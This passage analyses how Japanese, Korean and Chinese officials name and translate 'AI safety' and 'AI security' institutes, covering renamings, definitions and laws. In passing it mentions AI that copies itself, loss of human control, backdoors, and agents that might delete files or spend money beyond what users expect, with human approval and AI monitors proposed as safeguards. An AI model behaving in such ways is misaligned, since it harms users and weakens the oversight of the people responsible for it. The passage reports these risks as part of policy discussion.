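The security clause is much narrower. It deals with weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside, so it is close to information security and to what the British government meant by "AI security" in 2023. It does not mention the state, crime or weapons. The phrase "attacks from outside" also leaves it unclear whether the clause covers model theft by an employee, although the clause says "such as" and the institute could easily include it.

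Transparency, the last part, differs in kind from the other four conditions, because a system that nobody can check does not necessarily hurt anyone. Transparency helps people find out whether the other four hold.

The definition does not mention loss of human control by name. It could come under social risks, but the institute does not single it out, whereas the British government did, both before and after renaming its own institute. The Japanese definition is closer to a code of good practice for companies that build and use AI than to a list of catastrophes.

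By this definition, security is already part of safety, so replacing sēfuti with sekyuriti would have named the whole institute after one of the five parts of safety. The loanword sēfuti and the native word anzensei both translate "safety", but the definition makes anzensei only one part of sēfuti.

Japanese officials do not keep to this ordering of the terms. The Cabinet Office treats the two words as equivalents when it writes that discussion of how to put "AI anzensei" into practice led Britain and the United States to set up their AI Sēfuti Insutityūto. The institute does much the same in its annual reports, which describe its job as studying the evaluation of anzensei on government instructions. Read literally, that description would leave out privacy and security. Sēfuti is mostly used for the institute and its publications, while anzensei is the general word for the subject.

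### The renamings in Japanese documents

The first of Japan AISI's two annual reports, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2024* (2025), is dated 5 February 2025, nine days before the British institute was renamed. By 31 March 2026, when the second appeared, the British institute, the American institute and the international network had all changed their names.

The Japanese institute has the same names in both reports, and both have the English subtitle "National status report of AI Safety in Japan". The definition of AI sēfuti, which includes the word sekyuriti, is also identical.

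In a comparison of staff numbers, the second report still calls the British and American bodies "British AISI" and "American AISI". The British abbreviation is not significant, because Britain kept it, but the American one is out of date, since the body had been CAISI for almost ten months. The institute also repeats a passage from 2025 which says that the scope of AI sēfuti varies by country, from the sekyuriti of AI systems to governance, law, intellectual property and personal data, and in the United States even to anzen hoshō. The passage uses the three words with different meanings. It also shows that the institute had noticed an American interest in national security before the American body dropped "safety" from its name.

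The second report does record the change of the network's name in December 2025, with a small error in the English. Elsewhere in the report, the institute still calls the network the "AISI international network", and it does not mention the British and American renamings. It uses a new phrase only in its account of a forum on trustworthy AI that it held with the Cabinet Office in January 2026. There it refers to foreign bodies in charge of "AI anzensei / sekyuriti", with a slash that allows for both kinds of name without translating either. In other passages, it still describes the same bodies as "concerned with AI sēfuti".

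Other parts of the government had followed the changes more closely. The Cabinet Office's slides from early 2026 devote a page to them, under a heading on the new emphasis on "security" and "standards" at leading countries' institutes. The slides describe Britain as having shifted from anzensei, such as the transparency, robustness and reliability of models, towards sekyuriti, such as evaluating whether criminals or attackers could use AI. They describe the American centre as now focused on competitiveness and national security. The slides give the new English names in Latin letters, with no Japanese translation.

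This reading differs from the British government's own account, in which the work would not change. It also uses sekyuriti in a different sense from the Japanese institute. In the institute's definition the word refers to attacks on AI systems, but in the Cabinet Office's description of Britain it refers to attacks and crimes that people commit with AI. The British change of 2025 therefore affected what Japanese officials could mean by the loanword, but not the name of their institute.

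The same slides leave the Japanese institute's names unchanged. The Cabinet Office repeated both names in April 2026, in a draft with a table that lists "AI Safety Institute" for Japan, "AI Security Institute" for Britain and "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" for the United States. The officials who wrote it clearly knew that theirs was now the only one of the three with "Safety" in its name. Neither the slides nor the draft contains a proposal to rename it. The Liberal Democratic Party's five recommendations of December 2025 do not include one either, although they take the British institute as the benchmark for size and quality.

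### More security work under the same name

In January 2025, before any of the renamings, the institute had five teams, one of them for security. By March 2026 it had added a sixth, for the use of AI in business, and the ministries for health, agriculture, and land and transport had also joined. All three ministries deal with safety in the everyday sense, such as the safety of medical devices or vehicles, and none is a security ministry.

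Even the institute's guides with sēfuti in the title cover attackers. One is on red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an opponent would. The first version came out in September 2024, and the institute added worked procedures in March 2025 after trying the method on a prototype. That month it also published a survey of known attacks on AI systems, which a communications ministry panel on AI security then used as a reference.

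In February 2025, the month of the British renaming, the institute also began a series of expert meetings on AI sekyuriti. The timing may be a coincidence, as the institute does not connect the two. It held further meetings in July and October 2025 and in January 2026. From the second meeting on, 11 associations from the IT industry took part alongside the invited experts. The institute gives the purpose as finding out what AI security actually is, since the term still has no settled definition. The discussions concentrate on three subjects:

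- hardening AI systems against cyberattacks;
- understanding the weak points of, and new threats to, social systems that have AI built into them;
- assessing how vulnerable such social systems are.

The second and third go beyond the security clause in the definition, which is about the AI systems themselves. A power grid that relies on AI to balance supply is a social system of this kind. An attack on the grid could do great damage even if nobody stole a model or changed its training data.

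In slides from early 2026, the Cabinet Office complained that the institute mainly wrote guides for companies and, unlike its foreign counterparts, lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or evaluate models. From a national security and cybersecurity perspective, the institute was not examining AI for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer people's thinking, or backdoors. The Cabinet Office attributed this to a shortage of people and money. The institute had 31 staff, some on loan from IPA and other agencies, compared with about 200 at the British institute.

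The government soon planned to enlarge the institute. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported on 12 December 2025 that the government intended to double the staff. On 23 December the cabinet adopted the underlying plan, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which has "Trustworthy AI" in its subtitle. By then Takaichi had set a higher target of 200 people, to match Britain. The increase had barely begun by March 2026, when the institute had about 30 people, including part-time staff. The April 2026 draft sets lower targets of 60 staff in the financial year 2026 and 100 by the financial year 2028.

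A supplementary budget of 8.8 billion yen was meant to pay for the expansion. The Cabinet Office wrote that the institute should then be able to evaluate AI "not only" for sēfuti but also for sekyuriti. The institute's own definition of sēfuti already includes sekyuriti, so the Cabinet Office was evidently using sēfuti in a narrower sense.

The planned work is nevertheless broader than Britain's. The roadmap lists evaluations covering chemical and biological weapons production, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute is also meant to give technical help with government inquiries into harm to people's rights, including discrimination by biased AI in education and hiring, which is outside the British institute's focus. The Cabinet Office wanted other ministries to lend the institute 13 officials, only three of them for AI security and national security, and five for guidelines in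 fields such as health and robotics, data quality and certification.

Pressure to work on security increased during 2026. In June the government published a draft revision of its six-month-old AI plan with more emphasis on AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government had in mind advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and would introduce penalties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The Cabinet Office also wants to become a joint supervisor of the institute, which requires a change in the law. That change would be an obvious occasion to rename the institute, but the April draft mentions only supervision and funding.

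The institute was still using its old name in the autumn of 2026. On 8 and 9 October it held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart, on the anzensei of AI. Two weeks later, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai, 2026) reported on the workshop and gave both institutes the katakana name AI Sēfuti Insutityūto. The headline used the shorter AI anzen kikan, "AI safety bodies".

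## South Korea: three words for safety and security

Japan wrote the English word "safety" in Japanese script, but South Korea used the Korean word *anjeon*. Its institute is the Ingongjineung Anjeon Yeonguso (인공지능안전연구소), literally "artificial intelligence safety research institute". Koreans often replace *ingongjineung* with "AI".

Korean has one main word for safety, anjeon, and divides what English speakers call security between two others, anbo and boan.

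| Word | Usual meaning | A Korean body or law that uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| anjeon (안전) | safety | Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, on the duty to ensure AI safety |
| anbo (안보) | national security | Gukga Anbosil, the National Security Office |
| boan (보안) | information security and the guarding of premises | the AI security industry division of the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) |

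### Anjeon, anbo and boan

Anjeon is the broadest of the three. *Definition and Scope of AI Safety* (Yoo, Noh and Cho, 2024) gives its dictionary meaning as a state without danger in which nobody can come to harm, or one in which the mind is at ease and the body is unhurt. Industries use it more narrowly to mean safety from their own hazards, as in nuclear, food, aircraft and construction safety. The suffix -seong turns it into anjeonseong, the property of being safe, and -sei works in much the same way in Japanese.

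Anbo is short for anjeon bojang, "guarantee of safety", which comes from the same Chinese characters as the Japanese anzen hoshō. Boan reverses the two syllables of anbo but means protecting information, computer systems and buildings from unauthorized access.

KISA, a public agency that deals with hacking, spam and personal data, is a good example of an institution that uses boan. According to ZDNet Korea's *KISA, AI본부·위협예방본부·랜섬웨어팀 신설*, it set up an AI boan industry division in February 2026 to handle policy, industrial development, technology and training. The new division's head previously ran KISA's division for the jeongbo boho industry. Jeongbo boho (information protection) is a second Korean term for information security. KISA also has an anjeon team, which handles health and safety at work.

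KISA's Korean name means "Korea Internet Promotion Agency" and contains neither anbo nor boan. "Security" appears only in the English name. The English names of AI institutes may differ from their native names in the same way, which is a reason not to read too much into them.

In the spring of 2026 the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which steers the government's AI policy, turned its task force on boan into a special committee. ZDNet Korea's *국가AI전략위, 몸집 키운다…'AI 3대 강국' 도약 박차* describes the committee's job in a sentence that uses all three words. The boan committee is to work with the anbo office, among others, on the anjeonseong of AI technology and on cyber boan. Both boan and anbo would be "security" in English.

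Korean has the distinction that the Center for AI Policy thought rare, and it divides security more finely than English does. But the Korean words do not strictly follow the intent test. Anbo refers to protecting the state from threats, while the use of boan depends mostly on what people are guarding. Anjeon covers harm to people in general, and Korean officials also use it for intentional harm.

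### How the institute got its name

In May 2024, during the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting, then science minister Lee Jong-ho said that the government would open an "AI Safety Institute" at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body based in Daejeon, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). He attributed the decision to anxiety about AI's risks to society, and promised closer cooperation among AI safety institutes and measures to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.

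Before the Korean institute opened, a 2024 report from the Software Policy & Research Institute by Yoo, Noh and colleagues was already calling the British, American and Japanese bodies AI Anjeon Yeonguso. It used the same name for the planned Korean one. Two of the report's four authors, Noh and Cho, had moved to the new institute by the end of the year. The Koreans therefore most likely translated "AI Safety Institute", imitating the British and the Americans as the Japanese did, but in their own vocabulary.

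The choice also suits the host, ETRI, which does technical research under the Ministry of Science and ICT. An institute with boan or anbo in its name would have fit better in a security agency. But the ministry also oversees KISA, so its officials knew the word boan well. The evidence that the name was copied from abroad is more direct. The name was in print before the institute existed, and every foreign institute that could have served as a model at the time used the word "safety".

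The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, six days after the launch of the international network in San Francisco. It started with eight staff, all on loan from ETRI. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, planned to have 18 staff by January and about 30 eventually. The British institute had about 130 at the time. Kim also planned agreements with Britain, the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan. On opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with the institute on policy, evaluation and research.

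Kim told reporters that the institute would not be a regulator. Asia Business Daily lists the risks that it was to deal with under three headings:

- technical limitations, such as malfunctions, hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and bias;
- loss of control, such as AI that copies itself, AI weapon systems and superintelligence;
- human misuse, such as harmful information, hacking and deepfakes.

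The third heading covers deliberate harm, and the second includes autonomous weapons, which would be a matter of anbo in most other settings. So from its first day, the institute used anjeon about as broadly as the British government had used "safety" in 2023. Kim planned to evaluate deepfakes first, because the government had already set aside money for 2025.

### "Institute" or "Research Institute"

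The institute's official English name leaves out the word "research", although yeonguso means "research institute". The Korea AI Safety Institute's home page gives the name as "AI Safety Institute", but a line below it describes the institute as "a global AI Safety Research Institute". Abroad, the institute adds the country to its name, as Japan's does, and uses the abbreviation Korea AISI.

English texts about South Korea often use the longer form. *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, Asia Business Daily's report on the opening, uses "AI Safety Research Institute" throughout, including in "International AI Safety Research Institute Network". The newspaper's other article from that day also uses "AI Safety Research Institute" for the British body. The newspaper produced that article with AI translation, and the software seems to have translated yeonguso into English each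 time, regardless of the foreign bodies' own names.

More careful translators also choose the longer form. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Korean AI law by the American research centre CSET, has "AI safety research institute". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (September 2025), a report by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, uses "AI Safety Research Institute (AISI)", although the abbreviation has no letter for "Research". All of these translators agree on "safety". Only the last part of the English name is in doubt, and nobody has suggested that anjeon might mean "security" here.

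### The native name in the AI Basic Act

Of the countries discussed so far, only South Korea has put its institute's name in a law. The National Assembly passed the law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, a month after the institute opened. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, 24 days before the British renaming, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

Article 12 is about the institute. The Korean law database's contents list of the Act, published under the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), gives the institute's name as 인공지능안전연구소 in Korean and "AI Safety Institute" in English. The institute's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies gives the same Korean name. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the institute's purpose under the Act as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI.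 This purpose does not depend on whether anyone intends the harm.

A South Korean minister could not easily rename the country's institute as Peter Kyle renamed Britain's in Munich, because changing the name in the Act takes a vote in parliament. The legislature has amended the Act twice since the British and American renamings, in October 2025 and January 2026. Between the Ministry of Science and ICT's 2025 contents list and the amended one, the National Artificial Intelligence Committee in Article 7 became the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and new articles appeared on research institutes and on help with the cost of AI products. The heading of Article 12, which covers the institute and is in the same chapter, did not change.

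The word "safety" appears in the Act's English headings for Article 12, Article 30 (on verification and certification) and Article 32. "Security" appears in none of the headings, though "securing" appears in those about obtaining skilled staff and technology.

Article 32 attracted the most attention. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that officials considered its legal duties for frontier AI a world first. ITIF objected that the article applies to systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which ITIF considers a poor predictor of risk. It wanted lawmakers to amend Article 12 instead, so that the institute could examine systems after their release. Both sides assumed that the subject was anjeon.

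### What the institute's staff mean by anjeon

Noh and Cho, who had joined the institute, wrote *Definition and Scope of AI Safety* with Yoo of the Software Policy & Research Institute, which published it on 30 December 2024. They thought the government could not make policy on AI anjeon while people used the term interchangeably with several others. To distinguish the terms, they compared definitions from international standards, the European Union, the OECD and NIST.

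| Term | Korean | Relation to safety in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthiness | silloeseong | the broadest concept: AI that is lawful, ethical, robust and accountable |
| Ethics | yulli | norms for developers and users, such as respect for basic rights |
| Responsible AI | chaegim inneun AI | ethical, technically safe AI whose providers take responsibility for errors |
| Accountability | chaengmuseong | providers disclose risks and answer for failures; part of broad safety |
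| Robustness | gyeongoseong | a system keeps performing in any circumstances; part of narrow safety |
| Reliability | anjeongseong | a system consistently behaves as intended |

Some of the confusion comes from translation. The Korean words for reliability (anjeongseong) and safety (anjeonseong) differ by one consonant, and Yoo, Noh and Cho note that Korean writers also translate "reliability" with the words for robustness or trustworthiness. Their own summary has the same problem. The Korean version lists four terms that people confuse with AI safety, but the English version lists five, apparently because it translates silloeseong as both "trustworthiness" and "reliability".

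Yoo, Noh and Cho arrive at two definitions of AI anjeon. In the narrow sense, it is a technical standard under which developers remove hazards and build in safeguards so that people can plan, develop and deploy an AI system without harm. Its four components are freedom from bias, explainability, robustness and transparency. In the broad sense, it is a state in which people have prepared well enough, by technical and institutional means, for everything that might disturb an AI system and for any damage its use might cause. This includes misuse by users and responsibility for physical, economic and social harm. They observe that international discussions, including the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, had moved towards the broad sense.

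The narrow sense here differs from the narrow English sense of safety because it depends on what engineers can do inside the system, not on whether anyone means harm. It includes bias, for instance. The risks listed under the broad sense go well beyond weapons and accidents, and include deepfake pornography, voice phishing, job losses, climate change, copyright infringement and the dominance of large technology companies. An institute that took all of this literally could rule out very little, so the definition is more useful as an overview of the subject than as a remit for 30 people.

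Their diagram of these concepts has no box for security, but the text mentions it in several places. Their glossary takes its definition of boanseong, the property of being secure, from an international standard, where it means protecting information so that each person or system has only the access it should have. They also cite the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which, like the 2025 edition, uses "AI security", or AI boan, only for protection against technical interference. A list of the components of trustworthiness includes boan and anjeonseong as separate items of equal rank. But the research they recommend for narrow safety includes protecting data and models from cyberattack, which is a matter of boan.

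This overlap resembles the definition of safety used by Japan's institute, in which security is one of five parts. The Korean study is less consistent, sometimes treating boan as part of anjeon and sometimes as a separate concept beside it, but boan could not replace anjeon as the name of the whole field in either case. The study does not use anbo, although one of the institute's sections works on national security.

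The legal scholar Kim Yun-myeong (2024) gives a similarly broad definition in *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스*, an article on regulation and governance for AI safety. He treats AI anjeon as the policy goal of keeping the public safe from any harm that arises when people develop or use AI, and suggests liability without fault and a shift in the burden of proof as effective ways to achieve it. Anjeon in this sense partly concerns who pays after an accident, a context where the word boan would make little sense.

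### Anbo or boan for the British institute

Until February 2025, Koreans could use the same words for the British institute's name and their own institute's. The British institute then became the AI Security Institute, so translators must now choose between the two Korean words for "security". It is unclear which one, if either, Korean officials and newspapers have settled on, but each would give readers a different idea of what the institute does.

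Boan would have been the right word for "AI security" as the British government used the term in 2023, to mean protecting AI systems against attackers. Yoo, Noh and Cho cite nearly the same definition. The 2025 meaning is harder to translate, because the examples in Kyle's letter to Parliament fall under different Korean words. Chemical and biological weapons fall under anbo, and cyberattacks usually fall under boan. Fraud partly fits boan, since KISA has a team that works against text-message phishing, but child sexual abuse fits neither word well. Kim Myung-joo lists loss of control, which Kyle also mentioned, as an anjeon risk.

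To a Korean reader, "AI boan institute" will probably suggest something like KISA, while "AI anbo institute" suggests a body close to the military or the intelligence services. Anbo fits better if the British list is read as covering harm serious enough to threaten the state or the public, but it makes the institute sound more like a defence body than it is. A writer can avoid the choice by using the abbreviation, as Japan's institute did when it kept writing "British AISI".

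### The institute after the renamings

The British and American changes had no visible effect on the South Korean names. On 8 July 2026 the institute signed an agreement with its Canadian counterpart, one of the five that Kim had planned in 2024. *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) uses names containing "Safety" for both institutes and does not contain the word "security". The institutes agreed to exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations, work on international standards for testing frontier AI, and examine the risks of AI-generated content.

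The announcement did include one piece of the new English vocabulary, a shared commitment to "AI measurement science". Kim also used "measurement science" in his statement. The term is close to the name that the international network had adopted seven months earlier. Kim used it alongside "safety standards", so it did not replace the existing vocabulary. He also compared his institute to a sherpa, a guide on the way to a safe AI era, and again denied that it was a regulator.

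Where the government did want more security work, it put the word in the names of other bodies. In early 2026, KISA gained an AI boan division and the presidential council gained a boan committee. Neither announcement mentions the British renaming, and cyberattacks in South Korea were reason enough for both. Because other bodies already had boan and anbo in their names, the government had less need to add either word to the institute's name.

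The Korea AI Safety Institute does some of this work itself. *Organization*, a chart of the institute's sections, lists "Response to AI risks in national security" among the policy section's duties, next to cooperation with safety institutes abroad. *AI Safety Policy*, a page on that section's duties, also lists national security risks, along with consulting, impact assessments and an information system on AI safety. National security (anbo) is therefore one task of an institute named for safety (anjeon), as it was at the British institute before its name changed.

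Kim described the institute's current work in an interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), published on 19 November, eight days before the institute's second anniversary. The headline gives his title with the institute's Korean name unchanged. The institute had tested models in the government's programme to build a Korean foundation model and had helped check AI systems before Kakao, a large internet company, and the National Assembly started using them. It had also worked with a Singaporean partner to study the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with other software. Kim said that results from abroad were not enough for Korea, because the same AI can perform differently on safety tests in English and in Korean.

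His main example of how testing has changed was cyberattacks. He explained that evaluators can no longer just give a model separate boan problems to solve, because they need to watch it find a weakness, get into a system and reach a target. He counts this as an anjeon evaluation, along with tests of whether AI helps people make dangerous chemicals or gets teenagers addicted.

Kim also talked about harm that nobody intends. An agent with more access than its user expects might delete important files or spend money, and the person who suffers may never have used AI. He wants a human to approve such steps in advance and a second AI system to monitor agents. The institute has asked the government for an isolated testing facility that Korean companies could share. It also plans to open an AI anjeon portal, possibly in early 2027, where the public can report harm. Eighty volunteers, called AI Anjeon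 Jikimi ("AI safety guardians"), started reporting errors and dangerous cases a week before the interview.

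## China: anquan and its English translations

Anquan (安全) has the same two characters as the Japanese anzen and the Korean anjeon, but it also covers the meanings of the Japanese anzen hoshō and the Korean anbo and boan. The Center for AI Policy noted that Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, and the terms for national security, cybersecurity and AI safety all contain it. A Chinese official therefore has to choose between "safety" and "security" only when an English text is needed. Chinese organisations often write their own English texts, so their choices are on record.

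### How compounds narrow anquan

Chinese speakers usually make anquan more specific by putting another word in front of it.

| Compound | Literal meaning | Usual English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| guojia anquan (国家安全) | anquan of the state | national security |
| wangluo anquan (网络安全) | anquan of networks | cybersecurity |
| shuju anquan (数据安全) | anquan of data | data security |
| neisheng anquan (内生安全) | anquan arising from within | inherent safety, or endogenous security |
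| yingyong anquan (应用安全) | anquan of applications | safety in applications |

The first three have settled translations, all with "security". Specialists also distinguish AI anquan from the older fields. One example is the research report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential state-linked think tank. CAICT writes that AI anquan involves more complex and varied carriers of risk than traditional wangluo anquan and shuju anquan, that its defences are still at an exploratory stage, and that testing is harder.

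The last two compounds come closest to a technical vocabulary for AI. In a Chinese engineering journal article on large language models, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use neisheng anquan for risks that come from a model's internal complexity and yingyong anquan for risks that come from its interaction with the outside world. The division depends on where a risk starts, not on whether anyone intends harm, so a hidden weakness in a model belongs to neisheng anquan even if only an attacker would exploit it.

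These terms have no settled English translation. Jia and colleagues translate anquan zhili (安全治理), the governance of anquan, as "Security Governance" in their English title, but the Chinese government's main document on the subject uses "safety governance". Gui (2024), who works at a Chinese centre for testing information security, uses "Safety" in the English title of an article and translates neisheng anquan as "endogenous security" in its English abstract.

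### One framework in two languages

That government document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), published by TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The framework, which isn't binding, lists AI risks, pairs them with countermeasures and advises developers and users. Its Chinese title, 人工智能安全治理框架, contains anquan once. TC260 also wrote the English text, so the English wording is an official Chinese choice.

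| English word | Where TC260 uses it |
| --- | --- |
| safety | the title; AI safety risks and their governance; both main classes of risk; guidelines for developers, service providers and users; "information and content safety"; public safety |
| security | national, economic and ideological security; data, network and supply chain security; "development and security"; flaws and vulnerabilities in software |
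| safety and security | the heading on identifying risks; governance mechanisms; incidents; the tests that developers should run; the title of the closing table |

The English translation of anquan depends mostly on the word next to it. It normally becomes "safety" next to "AI". It becomes "security" next to words for the state, the economy, data or networks, because English already has fixed phrases such as "national security" and "data security". TC260 often uses both words when it describes tests or incidents in general.

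Intent explains much less. TC260 puts model theft, adversarial attacks (inputs that an attacker designs to mislead a model) and backdoors under "inherent safety risks". It puts help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under "safety risks in AI applications". Judged by intent, all of these would be security matters.

Conversely, TC260 writes that hallucinations and wrong decisions by AI in areas such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis will pose "security threats" to users' personal safety. Most English-speaking engineers would call those safety problems. The heading above this passage is "Inducing traditional economic and social security risks", and an English reader could take "social security" to mean pensions.

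TC260 comes close to the English engineers' distinction once, in a passage on emergency response that separates "AI safety hazards" from "AI security threats". Elsewhere the choice of word looks accidental. The main text recommends training "AI safety talents" and promoting "AI safety education", but the table at the end uses "AI safety and security" for both, so the translators probably had no rule.

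The use of "security" in the framework's first principle has a diplomatic origin. The principle sets out a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", with equal emphasis on "development and security". Both phrases correspond closely to the Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which the foreign ministry published in 2023, before the Bletchley summit. That text uses anquan guan (a view or concept of anquan) and fazhan he anquan bingzhong (equal weight on development and anquan). Balancing development and anquan is one of President Xi Jinping's core messages. "Security" is the usual English for anquan in this political formula, which is why it appears in the first principle even though the framework's title uses "safety".

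TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, so if English names followed the host agency's field, one would expect its framework to be called the "AI Security Governance Framework". The framework does not explain its title. The wording may have been chosen partly to reach foreign readers, since one of the framework's declared aims was to build consensus among governments, and "AI safety" was the common term at international summits in 2024.

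### The 2025 revision

Framework 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, seven months after the British renaming, again with an official English translation that had "Safety" in its title. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, the main changes were a third class of risks and a scale of five risk levels. The new class covers the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. The original had mentioned some social effects as ethical risks within the class on applications.

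None of this made "security" a better title. Job losses and energy use are not attacks, though they are hardly "safety" in the engineers' narrow sense either. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes passages showing that the English text still used both words. The framework recommends an "AI safety assessment system" and better assessment of how "security flaws" spread from open-source models to the products built on them. It also gives more attention to weapons and to loss of human control. An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the requirement that humans keep the final decision.

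Anquan can cover concerns that an English institute's name would need several words to describe. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote in a commentary that the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper.

Chinese media also use more than one translation. The China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) uses the official English title but links to an earlier China Daily story with "security governance framework" in its headline. A reader who searched for only one term could miss some of the coverage.

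### The association and its names

China had no AI safety institute when the international network began, and was not a member. The body that now presents itself as the Chinese counterpart held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA.

The official Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. It appears alongside the official English name in the AI commitments that the organization's members launched in Shanghai in July 2025, which the Chinese technology news site IT Home (2025) printed in full in both languages.

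| Chinese | Meaning | English name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhongguo (中国) | China | China |
| rengong zhineng (人工智能) | artificial intelligence | AI |
| fazhan (发展) | development | Development, but after "Safety" |
| yu (与) | and | and |
| anquan (安全) | safety or security | Safety, but before "Development" |
| yanjiu (研究) | research | (missing) |
| wangluo (网络) | network | Association |

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translates the name literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name reverses the order of "development" and "safety", leaves out "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

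The most interesting difference is that the English name reverses the Chinese order, which puts development first, as the political formula does. A Chinese reader will recognise the formula, and an English reader will probably notice the likeness to "AI Safety Institute". The association has not explained the reversal, but it fits the role the association wanted abroad. The summit's event registration page called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", and its web address was cnaisi.cn. The same two Chinese words, fazhan and anquan, are translated as "development and security" in TC260's principles and as "Safety and Development" in the association's name.

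The English name was not quite settled at the launch. DigiChina found an older website, first archived in September 2024, with the same Chinese name and the English name "China AI Development and Safety Network", although it is unclear who ran it. The day after the Paris event, one of the organisers published a news item, Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), which kept the Chinese order but already used "Association". As late as September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on Chinese policy, used "China AI Safety and Development Network".

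All of these versions use "safety", but the association used "security" when it described its partners. In early February 2025 its website, which was only in English, offered dialogue with "AI security research institutions around the world". DigiChina quoted this on 6 February, eight days before the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Until then, every foreign institute with either word in its name used "safety", so the wording was not copied from them. The website's writers had probably translated anquan with its other dictionary equivalent.

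The association is a group of eight existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It was not clearly a government office at its launch, so it does not quite fit the description by Araujo and colleagues. Beijing and Shanghai each had a local AI safety institute or similar body by then, but the association included neither body. Researchers still tend to count it with the other national institutes, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) do in the title *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

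The China AI Safety and Development Association kept its English name after the renamings of 2025. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), published on 22 July, still uses that name for the event's organiser. In 2025, Geopolitechs expected the association to lose its importance, because the Chinese government had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI that could represent it abroad. The association was evidently still holding meetings a year later. The Chinese name could not reflect the British change from "safety" to "security", because *anquan* translates both words.

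### Does the choice of word mislead readers?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge called 人工智能安全承诺, the AI anquan commitments. The English version used "AI safety and security". *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), an article by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes how Western readers understood the pledge. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, saw "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

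China Media Project thinks this was largely a misreading. In spring 2025 the Chinese authorities issued standards for generative AI, also in the name of anquan, and ten of the 17 companies had contributed to them. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Sample questions from a body involved in the drafting treat support for human rights as a possible threat to state power. China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Two only described the government's efforts to preserve the culture, and the third recommended some programmes but also praised government initiatives.

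Western readers had taken "AI safety" in their own field's usual sense, which often refers to catastrophic risks. But "AI security" would not have been much better, because it would have made them think of hackers, and neither term suggests the censorship of political criticism. CSET, which also translated the Korean AI law, addresses this problem in its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft Chinese standard, by warning that "safety and security" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

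The evidence against Singer's reading is indirect, because China Media Project infers what the companies meant in one text from what the state requires in another. The bilingual version of the commitments from July 2025 covers safety teams, testing before release, data, infrastructure, transparency, frontier risks and international cooperation, but does not mention socialist values. However, IT Home reports that the passages on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation were new in that version, so the pledge Singer read in 2024 gave weaker support for a consensus on catastrophic risk than the later one does.

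These commitments also show how Chinese translators can avoid choosing between "safety" and "security" by using both. The English title translates a single anquan as "Security and Safety". The text uses "security" alone for data and infrastructure, and "safety" alone where large models have to be tested for anquanxing and reliability. Anquan zhili, which TC260 translates as "safety governance", becomes "safety, security and governance" in one commitment and "safety and security governance" in another. Using both words avoids picking the wrong one, but an English reader learns less about what a particular sentence means.

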